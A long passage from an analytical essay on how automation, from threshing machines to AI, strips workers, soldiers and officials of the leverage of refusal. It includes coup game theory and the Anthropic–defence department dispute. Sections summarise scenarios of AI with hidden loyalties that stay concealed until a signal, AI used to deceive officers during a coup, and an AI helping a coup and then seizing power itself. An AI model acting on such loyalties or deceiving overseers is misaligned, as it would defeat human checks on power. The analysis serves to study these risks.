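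That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided machines where they feared trouble, or bought them in places that were restless for some other reason. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects whether a parish has machines but should not affect riots in any other way. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and farmers mostly grew it on lighter soils, so parishes with a lot of heavy clay had fewer machines, whatever the mood of their labourers. Before 1830 these parishes had been no calmer than others, which supports the method.

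### Why the two estimates differ so much

The simple comparison, adjusted for population, region and other differences, gives about 0.35 extra riots per recorded machine. The instrument gives about 6.6, almost nineteen times as many. The larger figure comes from dividing one difference by another. A parish that was all clay had 0.214 fewer riots than a parish with no clay, and 0.033 fewer recorded machines:

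0.214 / 0.033 ≈ 6.5

(The unrounded figures give 6.6.)

Caprettini and Voth think the simple estimate is too low, mainly because their data missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these (11%) had advertised one. Many parishes in the "no machine" group therefore had both machines and riots, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were. If farmers also avoided machines where they expected violence, that would lower the simple estimate further.

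But missing machines can inflate the larger estimate as well. If the newspapers and surveys recorded only 11% of machines everywhere, soil would have changed the real number of machines by about 0.3 per parish, not 0.033. Dividing 0.214 by 0.3 gives only 0.7 riots per machine. This calculation is rough because the 11% comes from parishes where rioters attacked machines and may not hold elsewhere.

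Another reason for caution is that if each of the roughly 600 machines in the data had caused 6.6 riots, there would have been almost 4,000 riots, but the data contain just under 3,000. Strictly, the estimate applies only to machines that farmers bought because their soil suited wheat, so one can't multiply it by all 600. It also has a wide margin of error, from about 3 to 10. The evidence that threshing machines caused unrest is good, but 6.6 should not be read as the number of riots that a real machine set off.

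### Other jobs, and the fate of the machines

In the half of parishes nearest a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. A labourer who could walk to a town and find work had less reason to burn a hayrick. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land, on which poor families had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method is too weak to use on half the parishes at a time.

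A blog post for LSE concludes that societies should consider better welfare and more alternative employment instead of slowing the technology down. This is sensible advice for preventing riots and hardship, but it does less to address concentrated power. A labourer who leaves for Manchester may be better off, but the village has one fewer person who can stand up to the landowner.

It is less certain that the riots slowed the adoption of machines. Caprettini and Voth (2017) stated in the abstract of a working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. They left this out of the published abstract in 2020, and the article doesn't test it. They may have cut the result for length, since the journal takes only short papers, but a finding missing from the published version is still weak evidence.

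The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé had similarly argued in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. If they were right, the labourers won something that the better organised Luddites had not. The gain did not last, because steam-powered threshing spread from the mid-nineteenth century.

### The vote went to other people

The riots also affected national politics. In 1831 at most 3% of the English population could vote, and farm labourers were not among them. That spring's general election was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs and the small group of Radicals supported and the Tories opposed.

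In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the Swing riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the share of seats that reform candidates won. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no detectable difference. The riots also did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was decided before most of the violence, so the rioting areas were not simply places that already leaned towards reform.

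Reform candidates won 42.9% of seats in the average constituency in 1830 and 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots explain about half of this rise, but the riots account for 5.2 of the 13.7 points by their figures, which is closer to two-fifths. Their other methods produce estimates two to five times as large, enough to explain the whole change.

A later study by the same economists, Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, found no such effect on politicians. It examined how English members of parliament voted on 22 March 1831, when the reform bill passed its second reading by 302 votes to 301. Rural violence in a member's area did not influence his vote. Urban violence had some influence, but petitions and peaceful agitation for reform mattered more. Members also considered whether the new map of constituencies would help or hurt their own electoral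 chances.

The two findings are compatible. Most members of parliament did not live in the places they represented, while voters in small market towns could see the fires. The second study also measured unrest by county, which would miss much of the fear if it spread only about as far as people could see smoke. The riots may have had little effect on the bill in March but helped considerably to elect the parliament that eventually passed it.

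The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to men occupying town property worth at least £10 a year and to the more substantial tenant farmers. It roughly doubled the English electorate, from 2–3% of the population to 4–6%, but farm labourers got nothing from it. The rioters had helped frighten the elite into sharing power, but only with other property owners, including the farmers whose machines the rioters had smashed. As the revolt model predicts, the elite conceded no more than it thought necessary.

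A special commission passed 252 death sentences on the labourers. The authorities carried out 19 executions and transported nearly 500 people to Australia. In 1834 the reformed parliament passed a new Poor Law that made relief harsher and tied it to the workhouse. The same year, Clifford recounts, a court sentenced six Dorset men to transportation for taking an illegal oath. They had in effect formed a union to protest about their pay, and they received a pardon after three years. Most farm labourers did not gain the vote until 1884, by which time many of the rioters were dead.

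### Wapping

Printers were among the most powerful workers in Britain in the early 1980s. Newspapers lose their value within a day, so even a short stoppage could cost a proprietor a full day's sales. The printers' unions largely controlled hiring in Fleet Street, the centre of the national press, and had kept out computer systems that let journalists type stories directly into the page layout.

Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, got around the print unions by secretly equipping a new plant at Wapping in east London, which it said was for a new evening paper. When the unions went on strike in January 1986, the company dismissed about 5,500 people and moved its four national papers to Wapping almost overnight. Several hundred workers, many recruited with the help of the electricians' union, ran the plant. Most of the journalists agreed to move there. A road haulage firm delivered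 the papers, so the company did not have to rely on railway workers, who might have refused to carry them.

The strikers picketed for more than a year, sometimes in their thousands, but the company did not lose a night's production. Recent laws had restricted picketing and sympathy strikes, and a court seized the assets of the largest print union. In February 1987 the unions gave up and accepted redundancy payments.

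Technology defeated the printers only because other workers cooperated. News International still needed electricians, journalists and drivers, and any of these groups could have stopped the papers by refusing to work. Like the 60 engineers in the electricity company, these workers had the leverage to protect the displaced group but little reason to use it. Many journalists resented the printers, and the electricians' union hoped to gain members. News International never granted that union the recognition it wanted, so even the people who had made the move possible did not gain a lasting voice in the company.

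### The docks

In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the American west coast instead accepted new machinery in return for a share of the gains. Employers paid $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for registered workers and promised them that they would not lose their jobs to machines. A docker with 25 years' service could retire with $7,920 on top of a pension. Casual workers, who were not on the full register, received far less protection.

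Dockers could make this bargain because no ship could unload without them. Employers had no replacement workforce, and a strike that closed every port on the coast left shippers with no convenient alternative. The union sold its power to obstruct while employers would still pay a lot for it. The bargain did not save the next generation's jobs. Shipping containers eliminated most dock work in the following decades, and the number of dockworkers in the port of New York fell from more than 30,000 in the 1950s to a few thousand.

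Each remaining docker became more powerful, since each now handled far more cargo. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. The strike lasted three days and won them a pay rise of 62% over six years. Negotiations over automation continued until January 2025. Under the resulting contract, employers may not introduce fully automated equipment, but they may add semi-automated cranes if they hire at least one worker for each.

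Politics also helped the dockers. The strike began five weeks before a presidential election, and President Biden refused to use his legal power to send them back to work. Donald Trump took the union's side in December, saying that the savings from automation were not worth the harm to American workers. Few displaced groups will have both parties competing for their support. The contract expires in 2030, and employers could spend the years until then preparing for the next dispute.

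### Hollywood

In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, and actors also went on strike, for 118 days. They wanted better pay and limits on AI. In *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, the journalist Brian Merchant says they had a better chance than the Luddites because their industry was already well organised. They also went on strike when AI could not yet write a usable script or replace a lead actor.

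The writers' contract restricted AI but did not ban it. Studios can't credit AI as a writer, use its output to reduce a writer's pay or credit, or require writers to use it. They must also tell a writer if any material they hand over came from AI. The contract left open whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts. Actors won rules on digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of a performer's face or voice. Producers need consent to make one and must pay for its use.

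These terms have proved useful but narrow. When a company promoted a wholly synthetic "actress" called Tilly Norwood in September 2025, the actors' union could point out that its contract required producers to give notice and bargain before using such a performer. Producers outside the contract had no such duty. The terms also could not guarantee that studios would hire anyone. The Writers Guild counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one, mainly because of the strike and a retreat from the streaming boom. Rules about credits did not help writers who had no work. Both contracts lasted only three years, so the unions had to negotiate their AI terms again in 2026.

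Video-game performers, who went on strike in July 2024 and settled about a year later, won a more unusual protection. During a strike, they can withdraw consent for companies to generate new material from their digital replicas. Without that right, a company could keep using a copy of a striking actor's voice, and the strike would put little pressure on it. Other workers whose employers train AI on their work could ask for a similar right, but it would be hard to enforce once a general-purpose model could do the job without copying anyone in particular.

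### Why some groups did better

The dockers and Hollywood writers negotiated before employers had a full substitute for them, whereas the printers went on strike when one was ready. The croppers were in between, since they could frighten the owners of small workshops but not the mill owners. An employer with a working replacement has little reason to offer workers anything for their consent. Workers therefore have the most to gain from bargaining early, when the threat still looks exaggerated and many of their colleagues see no need to bargain.

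AI may make it harder for workers to recognise the right moment to fight back. The printers had some chance of noticing a large industrial plant in east London, but clerks might not notice that their employer had spent six months testing software on copies of their files. If firms automate several tasks at once when the price falls slightly, as Gans and Goldfarb's model suggests, a group of workers could go from indispensable to replaceable within a single contract.

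It also helped workers to control a chokepoint, a place such as a port where a few people can halt something that many others need. Threshing was much less of a chokepoint, since a farmer could spread it over the winter. The printers had one but lost it when the company found another route. The dockers were harder to bypass because building another port takes many years and their union also covered the neighbouring ports.

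Allies help displaced workers most when the allies' own labour is still needed. The Luddites' neighbours could hide them but could not stop a mill, whereas the actors could stop a film that the writers had already finished. The law partly determines whether workers who are still needed may strike in support of displaced ones. British law in 1986 exposed unions to heavy penalties for sympathy strikes, and American law forbids many of them. A government that wanted to give displaced groups a better chance could change these rules without predicting which jobs AI will take.

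Modern workers have votes, which most Luddites and all the Swing labourers lacked. Suppose the five groups of workers in the earlier bargaining example are equally large and elect a government that could regulate the owner. After the owner replaces two groups, the displaced are 40% of voters. The other three groups have gained so far and could vote to let automation continue. After the third replacement, the displaced are 60% of voters. They can no longer strike, but if elections still work, they can vote to tax the owner or restrict the machines.

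Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a general claim about democracies. It holds for a small group that is already replaceable and has no allies, but it holds for a large displaced group only if something has weakened the group's vote or the government's ability to enforce laws on owners. The danger is greater if replacement happens one group at a time, because each group may fight alone while the others are still doing well.

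### Educated workers as organisers

Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens first have degrees. The complexity scientist Turchin argues that this makes AI more dangerous to social stability than earlier machines. In his account, poverty and anger don't produce revolutions without organisers, who usually come from "counter-elites", ambitious and educated people who expected a place among the powerful and did not get one.

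Turchin is most worried about lawyers. He notes that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro trained as lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. Starting salaries have split into two clusters, with about a quarter of those reported near $190,000 and about half near $60,000. Many graduates in the lower cluster have large debts. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work.

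If Turchin is right, premise 4 is weaker than the defeats of hand workers suggest, because unemployed lawyers know how to draft a bill, sue a company and run a campaign. But the list of revolutionary lawyers is poor evidence because it covers only cases where a revolution occurred. Lawyers are common among leaders of every kind, including those who defend the existing order, and most unemployed lawyers have never led a revolt. The 44% figure is a measure of exposure, not a forecast of job losses. In reply to a reader, Turchin agreed that the number of Americans in the age group most prone to unrest was falling, though he did not think the size of that group was the most important cause of instability.

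Even a successful revolt might not spread power more widely. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro each helped to overthrow a narrow elite, then took part in a government that concentrated power and suppressed its opponents. A counter-elite wants positions for itself, so displaced professionals could stop fighting once they had them, much as the middle-class reformers of 1832 settled for getting the vote themselves.

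*Who Should Own the Robots?*, a July 2026 opinion essay in The New Republic, makes the opposite prediction. It argues that knowledge workers are among the least likely to think of themselves as labour, and that AI may eliminate their roles before they form a common identity. One software engineer in the essay describes his new job as "more like an AI manager" and seems proud of it. The essay also notes that workers at a major American technology company first formed a certified bargaining union only in 2022. A few anecdotes can't establish how millions of people will react, and Hollywood's writers show that educated workers can organise very well. But those writers had inherited a union from the 1930s, and most programmers and analysts have none.

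AI's effect on hiring may be a bigger obstacle. Croppers and printers worked side by side, knew one another and knew which machine had replaced them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the employment shortfall among young people in occupations exposed to AI came from firms hiring fewer of them. Someone who sends out 200 applications and gets no interviews has no workplace to picket and no colleagues to strike with. They may not even know whether AI was the reason. These people could still organise as voters, tenants or debtors, but they would have to find each other first.

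So far the most effective American opposition to AI has come from people who live near data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. Local opponents had helped block or delay $64 billion worth of data centres by March 2025, according to the tracking project Data Center Watch. In early 2026 legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed moratoriums on new ones. Most opponents complain about electricity bills, water and noise, and few say AI took their job.

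Opponents of data centres have found a way to obstruct companies that does not depend on withholding work, because a company needs land, power and usually a local permit before it can build. Displaced workers who joined them could gain some leverage like the dockers'. It would be greatest before construction, since a finished data centre needs few staff. But a company that one county turns away can apply to another.

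## Replacing soldiers, police and officials

The dockers and printers had leverage because their employers lost money whenever they stopped work. Soldiers, police officers and officials produce little that anyone sells, but a ruler can't force much on an unwilling population without them. There are also few of them. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, roughly one adult in 200. If AI replaced half of them, the unemployment rate would rise by less than half a percentage point, but the president would need the cooperation of far fewer people to use force.

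### When security forces refuse

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected the best-known evidence on refusal in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. They attribute this partly to nonviolent campaigns attracting more people, including friends and relatives of those who have to suppress them. The largest nonviolent campaigns had about a 60% chance of causing defections in the security forces, far higher than the chance for the smallest ones. A defection could mean officers ignoring an order or whole regiments changing sides.

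In October 2000, for example, crowds stormed the Serbian parliament after President Milošević refused to accept that he had lost an election. Most of the police held their fire. Chenoweth has described one officer who said he didn't shoot because he knew his children were in the crowd.

Defections help campaigns against a ruler succeed, but they are also partly a result of that success, because soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who is already losing. Refusal has also become a less reliable check. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. Police forces had automated very little by then, so rulers must have found other ways to keep control.

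One person's refusal often achieves nothing. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party jailed him and replaced him, and his soldiers took part in the killing. A ruler needs only to find enough people who will obey. If a police force has 5,000 officers and clearing a square takes 1,000, the ruler can still clear it when 80% would refuse, as long as someone knows which officers are reliable. If cameras and drones cut the number needed to 200, the ruler can clear it even when 96% would refuse.

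Rulers have long tried to secure loyal forces by recruiting people who have no ties to the crowds they may have to confront. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy filled much of its police force with Sunni recruits from abroad, and these forces stayed loyal during the mostly Shia uprising of 2011. Machines would take this approach further, since they have no family ties to anyone.

### How coups succeed

In a coup, soldiers or other insiders seize the government by force or the threat of it. Forethought cites figures of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that coups are mainly coordination problems. Most officers want to avoid both fighting their own army and ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

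A made-up example shows why this helps a small group of plotters. A battalion commander hears on the radio that the army has taken power. Joining a coup that succeeds is worth 10 to the commander, perhaps as a promotion, and joining one that fails costs 50, perhaps as a prison sentence. If the chance of success is p, joining is worth

10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

which is positive only if p is above 83%. Resisting is worth 10 if the coup fails and costs 50 if it succeeds, or 10 − 60p overall, which is positive only if p is below 17%. Anywhere in between, the commander does best to stay in barracks. If the other commanders reason in the same way, the plotters face no opposition.

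Plotters therefore need to convince other officers that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they go to the radio or television station so early. The political scientist Erica De Bruin writes, in a passage from her book on preventing coups quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, that plotters who have coordinated widely beforehand may not need to move any troops and can just announce that they are in charge. Singh found that attempts by the most senior commanders succeeded roughly two-thirds of the time, compared with less than a third for attempts from the lowest ranks. Generals can more easily shape what everybody expects because they can call meetings and give orders.

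The commander in the example cares only about personal rewards and will resist only if the coup's chance of success is below 17%. If loyalty to the constitution makes resistance worth an extra 20, that threshold rises to 50%. In February 1981, about 200 Spanish civil guards took parliament hostage and a general sent tanks into Valencia. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the armed forces to defend the constitution. Few other units joined, and the coup had collapsed by the next day.

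The owner of an automated battalion doesn't have to persuade it that the coup will succeed, so it can move first while human commanders are still waiting to see whether the coup will work. The plotters also avoid much of the recruiting, which is the most dangerous part of a conspiracy because the people they approach might report them.

### Is a small automated force enough?

Forethought's paper cites three cases as evidence that a partly automated army might be enough for a coup. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew the president, in Dahomey 60 did the same, and in Ghana 10 carried out a coup. These cases are weaker evidence for the claim than the small numbers make them seem.

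The Gabonese coup, which the paper dates to 1963, took place in February 1964 and lasted about two days. About 150 soldiers, gendarmes and police dragged President Léon M'ba from his bed without firing a shot, but French paratroopers then put him back in power. Ruth First, who wrote about African coups, mentions Gabon as a country where outside force restored a government that had already fallen. The plotters were also a fairly large group compared with Gabon's entire army, which had about 600 men.

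Baynham confirms in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa* that 60 paratroopers succeeded in removing General Soglo in a coup in Dahomey, now Benin, in December 1967. According to Baynham, Soglo had been using the army to break strikes. Major Kouandété disliked this and decided to use his units to depose Soglo instead. The coup was therefore also an example of soldiers refusing to carry out repression. If machines had been breaking the strikes, Soglo might have stayed in power.

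The ten soldiers who started Ghana's coup of December 1981 were acting for Jerry Rawlings, a former head of state with a large following in the lower ranks. Many other soldiers joined him once it began. Someone who started a coup with an automated force could not count on that kind of popularity.

Baynham gives other examples of small forces, such as the 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000 who overthrew Ghana's President Nkrumah in 1966. But a list of successful coups leaves out small groups that failed. In April 1967 about 120 Ghanaian soldiers captured the radio station and killed one of the country's leading generals, but their coup failed within a day. In December 2025 soldiers in Benin announced on television that they had taken power, but they failed to capture the president, and loyal troops defeated them with help from Nigeria.

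These cases support the claim that very few people can carry out a coup. The result depends on whether the rest of the army stays out, and the cases don't show that it will. Forethought lists several reasons others might not intervene, including fear of bloodshed, confusion about what is happening and a belief that the coup is popular. It also says that mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In such a country, a president with one automated brigade would still face many human brigades with reasons to resist.

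### Forethought's three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought describe three ways AI could make human supporters less necessary. They wrote in April 2025 that all three would require AI far more capable than existed then.

Developers could make AI systems openly loyal to one leader by training them to put that person's orders first. This could happen without a plot. In one scenario, a military buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and its head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that they obey presidential orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the president but never settle which comes first. The robots then obey some illegal orders. Human soldiers who face such conflicts don't all resolve them in the same way, but every copy of a robot's software might.

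Hidden loyalties are harder to guard against. An AI system could appear to serve the army or a ministry while working for someone else. Forethought thinks executives at leading AI companies are the people most likely to create such a system, especially if AI has replaced most of the staff who would have noticed. A system with a hidden loyalty might also help to build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them. Researchers have trained models to conceal a goal until a certain signal appears, but Forethought describes the deception in existing systems as basic and easy to discover. How easy it remains to discover depends on whether auditors have tools as good as the company's.

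A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. AI companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good safety reasons not to release the most dangerous abilities at all. A group with such access could become very powerful even if the army had not replaced any soldiers with AI.

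Exclusive access could also help plotters with the coordination problem. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters use it to tell all of them that the coup has already succeeded. This could be more convincing than a radio announcement to sceptical officers who can ring one another, because the officers trust the adviser and consult it separately.

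These arguments rest on scenarios, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is. They also describe different problems. Open loyalty is the clearest case of replacement, because a person who might have refused is gone. Hidden loyalties can defeat a check that everyone believes is still working. Exclusive access gives a small group new abilities whether or not anyone loses a job.

### How far replacement has gone

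No country had replaced its soldiers with AI by late 2026. Fox News reported this year that the US military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions. US policy on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets, without a person approving every shot.

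Both sides in Ukraine now do much of their killing with drones. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only ground robots and flying drones. People controlled the machines remotely, and Ukraine continued to conscript infantry. These operators can still refuse orders, but distance separates them from the people they are fighting. A drone pilot 20 kilometres away would not see relatives in a crowd as clearly as the Serbian police could.

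In policing, AI mostly finds people for officers to stop. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025 and reported 962 arrests. An officer still had to decide whether to approach each person the system flagged. No police force could have employed enough people to compare three million faces with a list of suspects, so the system increased the government's reach without replacing anyone.

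Civil servants are easier to replace than soldiers because most of their work is already on a computer. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme replaced manual checks with software far simpler than modern AI. Officials had been checking about 20,000 possible welfare overpayments a year. From 2016 the government let a system raise debts automatically from averaged income data, at up to 20,000 cases a week. The scheme unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. Staff who still worked on it complained, but their complaints no longer slowed it down. Court cases eventually stopped it, and a royal commission condemned it in 2023.

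Robodebt, though not designed to seize power, illustrates Forethought's point that governments have legal powers they seldom use fully because they lack the staff. A government with cheap AI officials could audit every opposition donor and none of its own, and each audit might be legal. A human tax inspector who noticed the pattern could refuse or tell a journalist.

The US federal government cut its civilian workforce from about 2.4 million to 2.1 million in 2025, mainly through resignations, retirements and dismissals. It did not have AI that could do most of these jobs. A leader can therefore remove officials without replacing them, but their work then goes undone. AI would leave less of that work undone, which would weaken one of the main reasons to keep people who might object.

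### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, offers the best evidence that governments reduce protest when they buy AI after unrest. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition companies, then compared these purchases with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest taken from news reports covering 2014 to 2020.

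Unrest and later purchases by local police might have been linked only because, for example, fast-growing cities had both more protests and more money for technology. The economists therefore used weather as an instrument, much as Caprettini and Voth used soil. Rain keeps protesters at home but shouldn't otherwise affect what the police buy a few months later. The economists found the same pattern when they looked only at unrest that the weather could explain.

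The researchers also used weather to test whether the technology worked. Weather that suits protest normally brings more unrest, but it brought less in places where the police had already bought more facial-recognition AI. The companies that won these contracts then developed more software for both governments and private customers, so a government's fear of protest also helped improve the technology.

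Some of the apparent effect could have other causes. Police who buy facial recognition may also hire informers or censor local news. If censorship grew at the same time, the news data could have missed protests that still took place. The technology did not make protest impossible. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against strict Covid controls. Police tracked down many of them afterwards, but the government dropped most of the controls within weeks.

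Facial recognition may weaken the check that police officers provide, even though it doesn't replace the officers who make arrests. Officers are most likely to defect when crowds are very large. If the police can identify and visit the first few hundred protesters, the crowd may never grow large enough for officers to refuse to attack it. These officers might be just as unwilling to shoot as the Serbian police were, but the government wouldn't need to order them to. Governments can therefore remove much of the danger of refusal well before they automate the officers' jobs.

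### Anthropic and the defence department

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier, refused the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. Its terms prohibited using its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In both areas, AI could replace people who might object to the work.

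In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to the summary of the later court opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth publicly ordered the department to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company it considers vulnerable to spying or sabotage. MeriTalk reported that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic.

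The department cancelled its contracts, barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on its work and ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the company's complaint that the department contradicted itself by wanting Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while treating it as a danger. The delay also roughly indicates how much leverage the company had, since the department needed Claude only until it could switch to something else. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply classified networks within hours of the deadline, and said that the agreement included similar limits.

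Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different legal powers. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a California judge ruled against the government in August and called one designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's responsibility. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) explains that the rulings do not directly contradict each other, because they concern different laws.

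Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had said at a hearing in May that she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic. She called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

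A reasonable democratic argument supports the department's position. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company that decides which lawful military operations may go ahead has a great deal of power. But "lawful" may be a weak limit when the law was written for human staff. A law that permits the government to buy location data was less threatening when analysts could read only a small part of that data.

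The dispute shows that a government can make refusal expensive, though not that the department planned to do either of the things Anthropic had prohibited. Anthropic told the court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Retired senior officers, former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting it, but none of them could give the department a reason to keep using Claude. Other suppliers will have noticed, and if the ruling stands, they may accept broader terms without a public argument.

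### Would armies trust machines with this?

One reason to expect armies to replace soldiers slowly is that they are cautious about weapons that might fail. Generals worry about machines that shoot their own side or start an accidental war. They also care about their own authority, and few would welcome a force that answered directly to the president.

That caution might not last through a war. If an enemy's drones react faster than human operators can, an army that requires human approval may lose. Caution about accidents also gives little protection against misuse, because a general who wants reliable weapons will want them to obey orders. Forethought notes that existing military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators responsible for making sure its use is legal. To prevent a coup, a machine would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander called legal, and many officers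 would consider that a defect.

Automated forces also need many people to keep them running. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. When the United States withdrew the Afghan air force's maintenance contractors in 2021, much of the fleet soon became unusable. Mechanics, like the engineers in the electricity company, can therefore have leverage over a government that depends on machines.

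Mechanics who refuse to work may not stop a coup in time, because a coup can be over in a day and an aircraft with no mechanic may fly for weeks. Soldiers who refuse to fire stop the shooting immediately, but mechanics would have to refuse before they knew what the machines were going to do, or hold out for weeks under a new ruler who could arrest them. Needing mechanics does make it harder to govern by force for years, unless the new ruler finds replacements or automates maintenance too.

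Suppliers face a similar problem. Anthropic told the appeals court that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is running on the military's classified networks, according to AM 590 The Answer. If so, the company could not have switched the model off during an operation it objected to, but it could have withheld the next version. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, said at the May hearing that AI three months later would be "totally different". A government needs its suppliers to keep cooperating only if the AI it already has isn't good enough for its purpose.

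A leader might also not trust the AI. One commenter on Forethought's paper objected that anyone who used AI to seize power would have to rely on it to hand over that power, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao raised the defence department's related concern that Claude is opaque. These are good reasons for a sensible ruler to hesitate. Forethought accepts that an AI system with its own goals might help with a coup and later take power for itself.

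Leaders' distrust of AI would protect the public only if it stopped them from replacing people with it. Rulers don't trust their human guards either, and many have lost power to them. A ruler who thinks an AI guard has a 5% chance of betraying them may prefer it to a human guard with a 10% chance, even if the AI would be a much worse ruler for everybody else. Leaders may also be wrong about the odds, particularly if the AI has passed every test they know how to give it.

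Rulers who distrust the army can also create separate security forces as a counterweight to it. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that these forces made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. An automated guard could also resist a coup, and it would not need an incentive to do so. The army would then be less able to remove a ruler as Kouandété's 60 paratroopers did, even if it hated its orders and nearly all its soldiers still had their jobs.

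## Who else could restrain the few: needed staff, rivals and the AI systems

Premise 5 is that once displaced groups have lost their leverage, nobody who remains restrains the few in command. This is open to doubt because a ruler with an automated guard still needs technicians, still has rivals at home and abroad, and may have reason to fear the guard itself.

But a restraint can protect some people and not others. The electricity company's engineers might refuse to let the director run the company alone, yet still let the protesting district lose its electricity. So we should ask both whether each possible restraint stops one person from ruling alone and whether it gives displaced people a voice.

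### Guards who choose the ruler

The Praetorian Guard, several thousand soldiers who protected the Roman emperors, also killed several of them. In AD 41 some of its officers murdered the tyrant Caligula. The Senate met to discuss restoring the republic, but other guardsmen had already taken Caligula's uncle Claudius to their camp, where they preserved rule by emperors by proclaiming him the next one. He promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay.

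In 193 the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to discipline it, and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won by promising each guardsman 25,000 sesterces, and ruled for about nine weeks. Septimius Severus then arrived with legions from the frontier, dismissed the whole guard and replaced it with his own soldiers.

The sultans of Egypt tried to get a more loyal guard by buying enslaved boys, mostly from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and training them as cavalry. These soldiers, the Mamluks, had no families in Egypt whose interests could compete with the sultan's. In 1250 they killed a new sultan who had begun giving important posts to his own followers, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. They kept importing boys to fill their ranks and mostly excluded their own Egyptian-born sons from the highest positions. Mamluk officers overthrew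 many sultans, so few rulers could ignore them, but ordinary Egyptians gained no say in government.

Guards strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to remove one, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth.

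Suppose taking the palace is worth 100 to the guard's officers, a failed attempt costs them 50, and they have a 60% chance of success. A coup is then worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40

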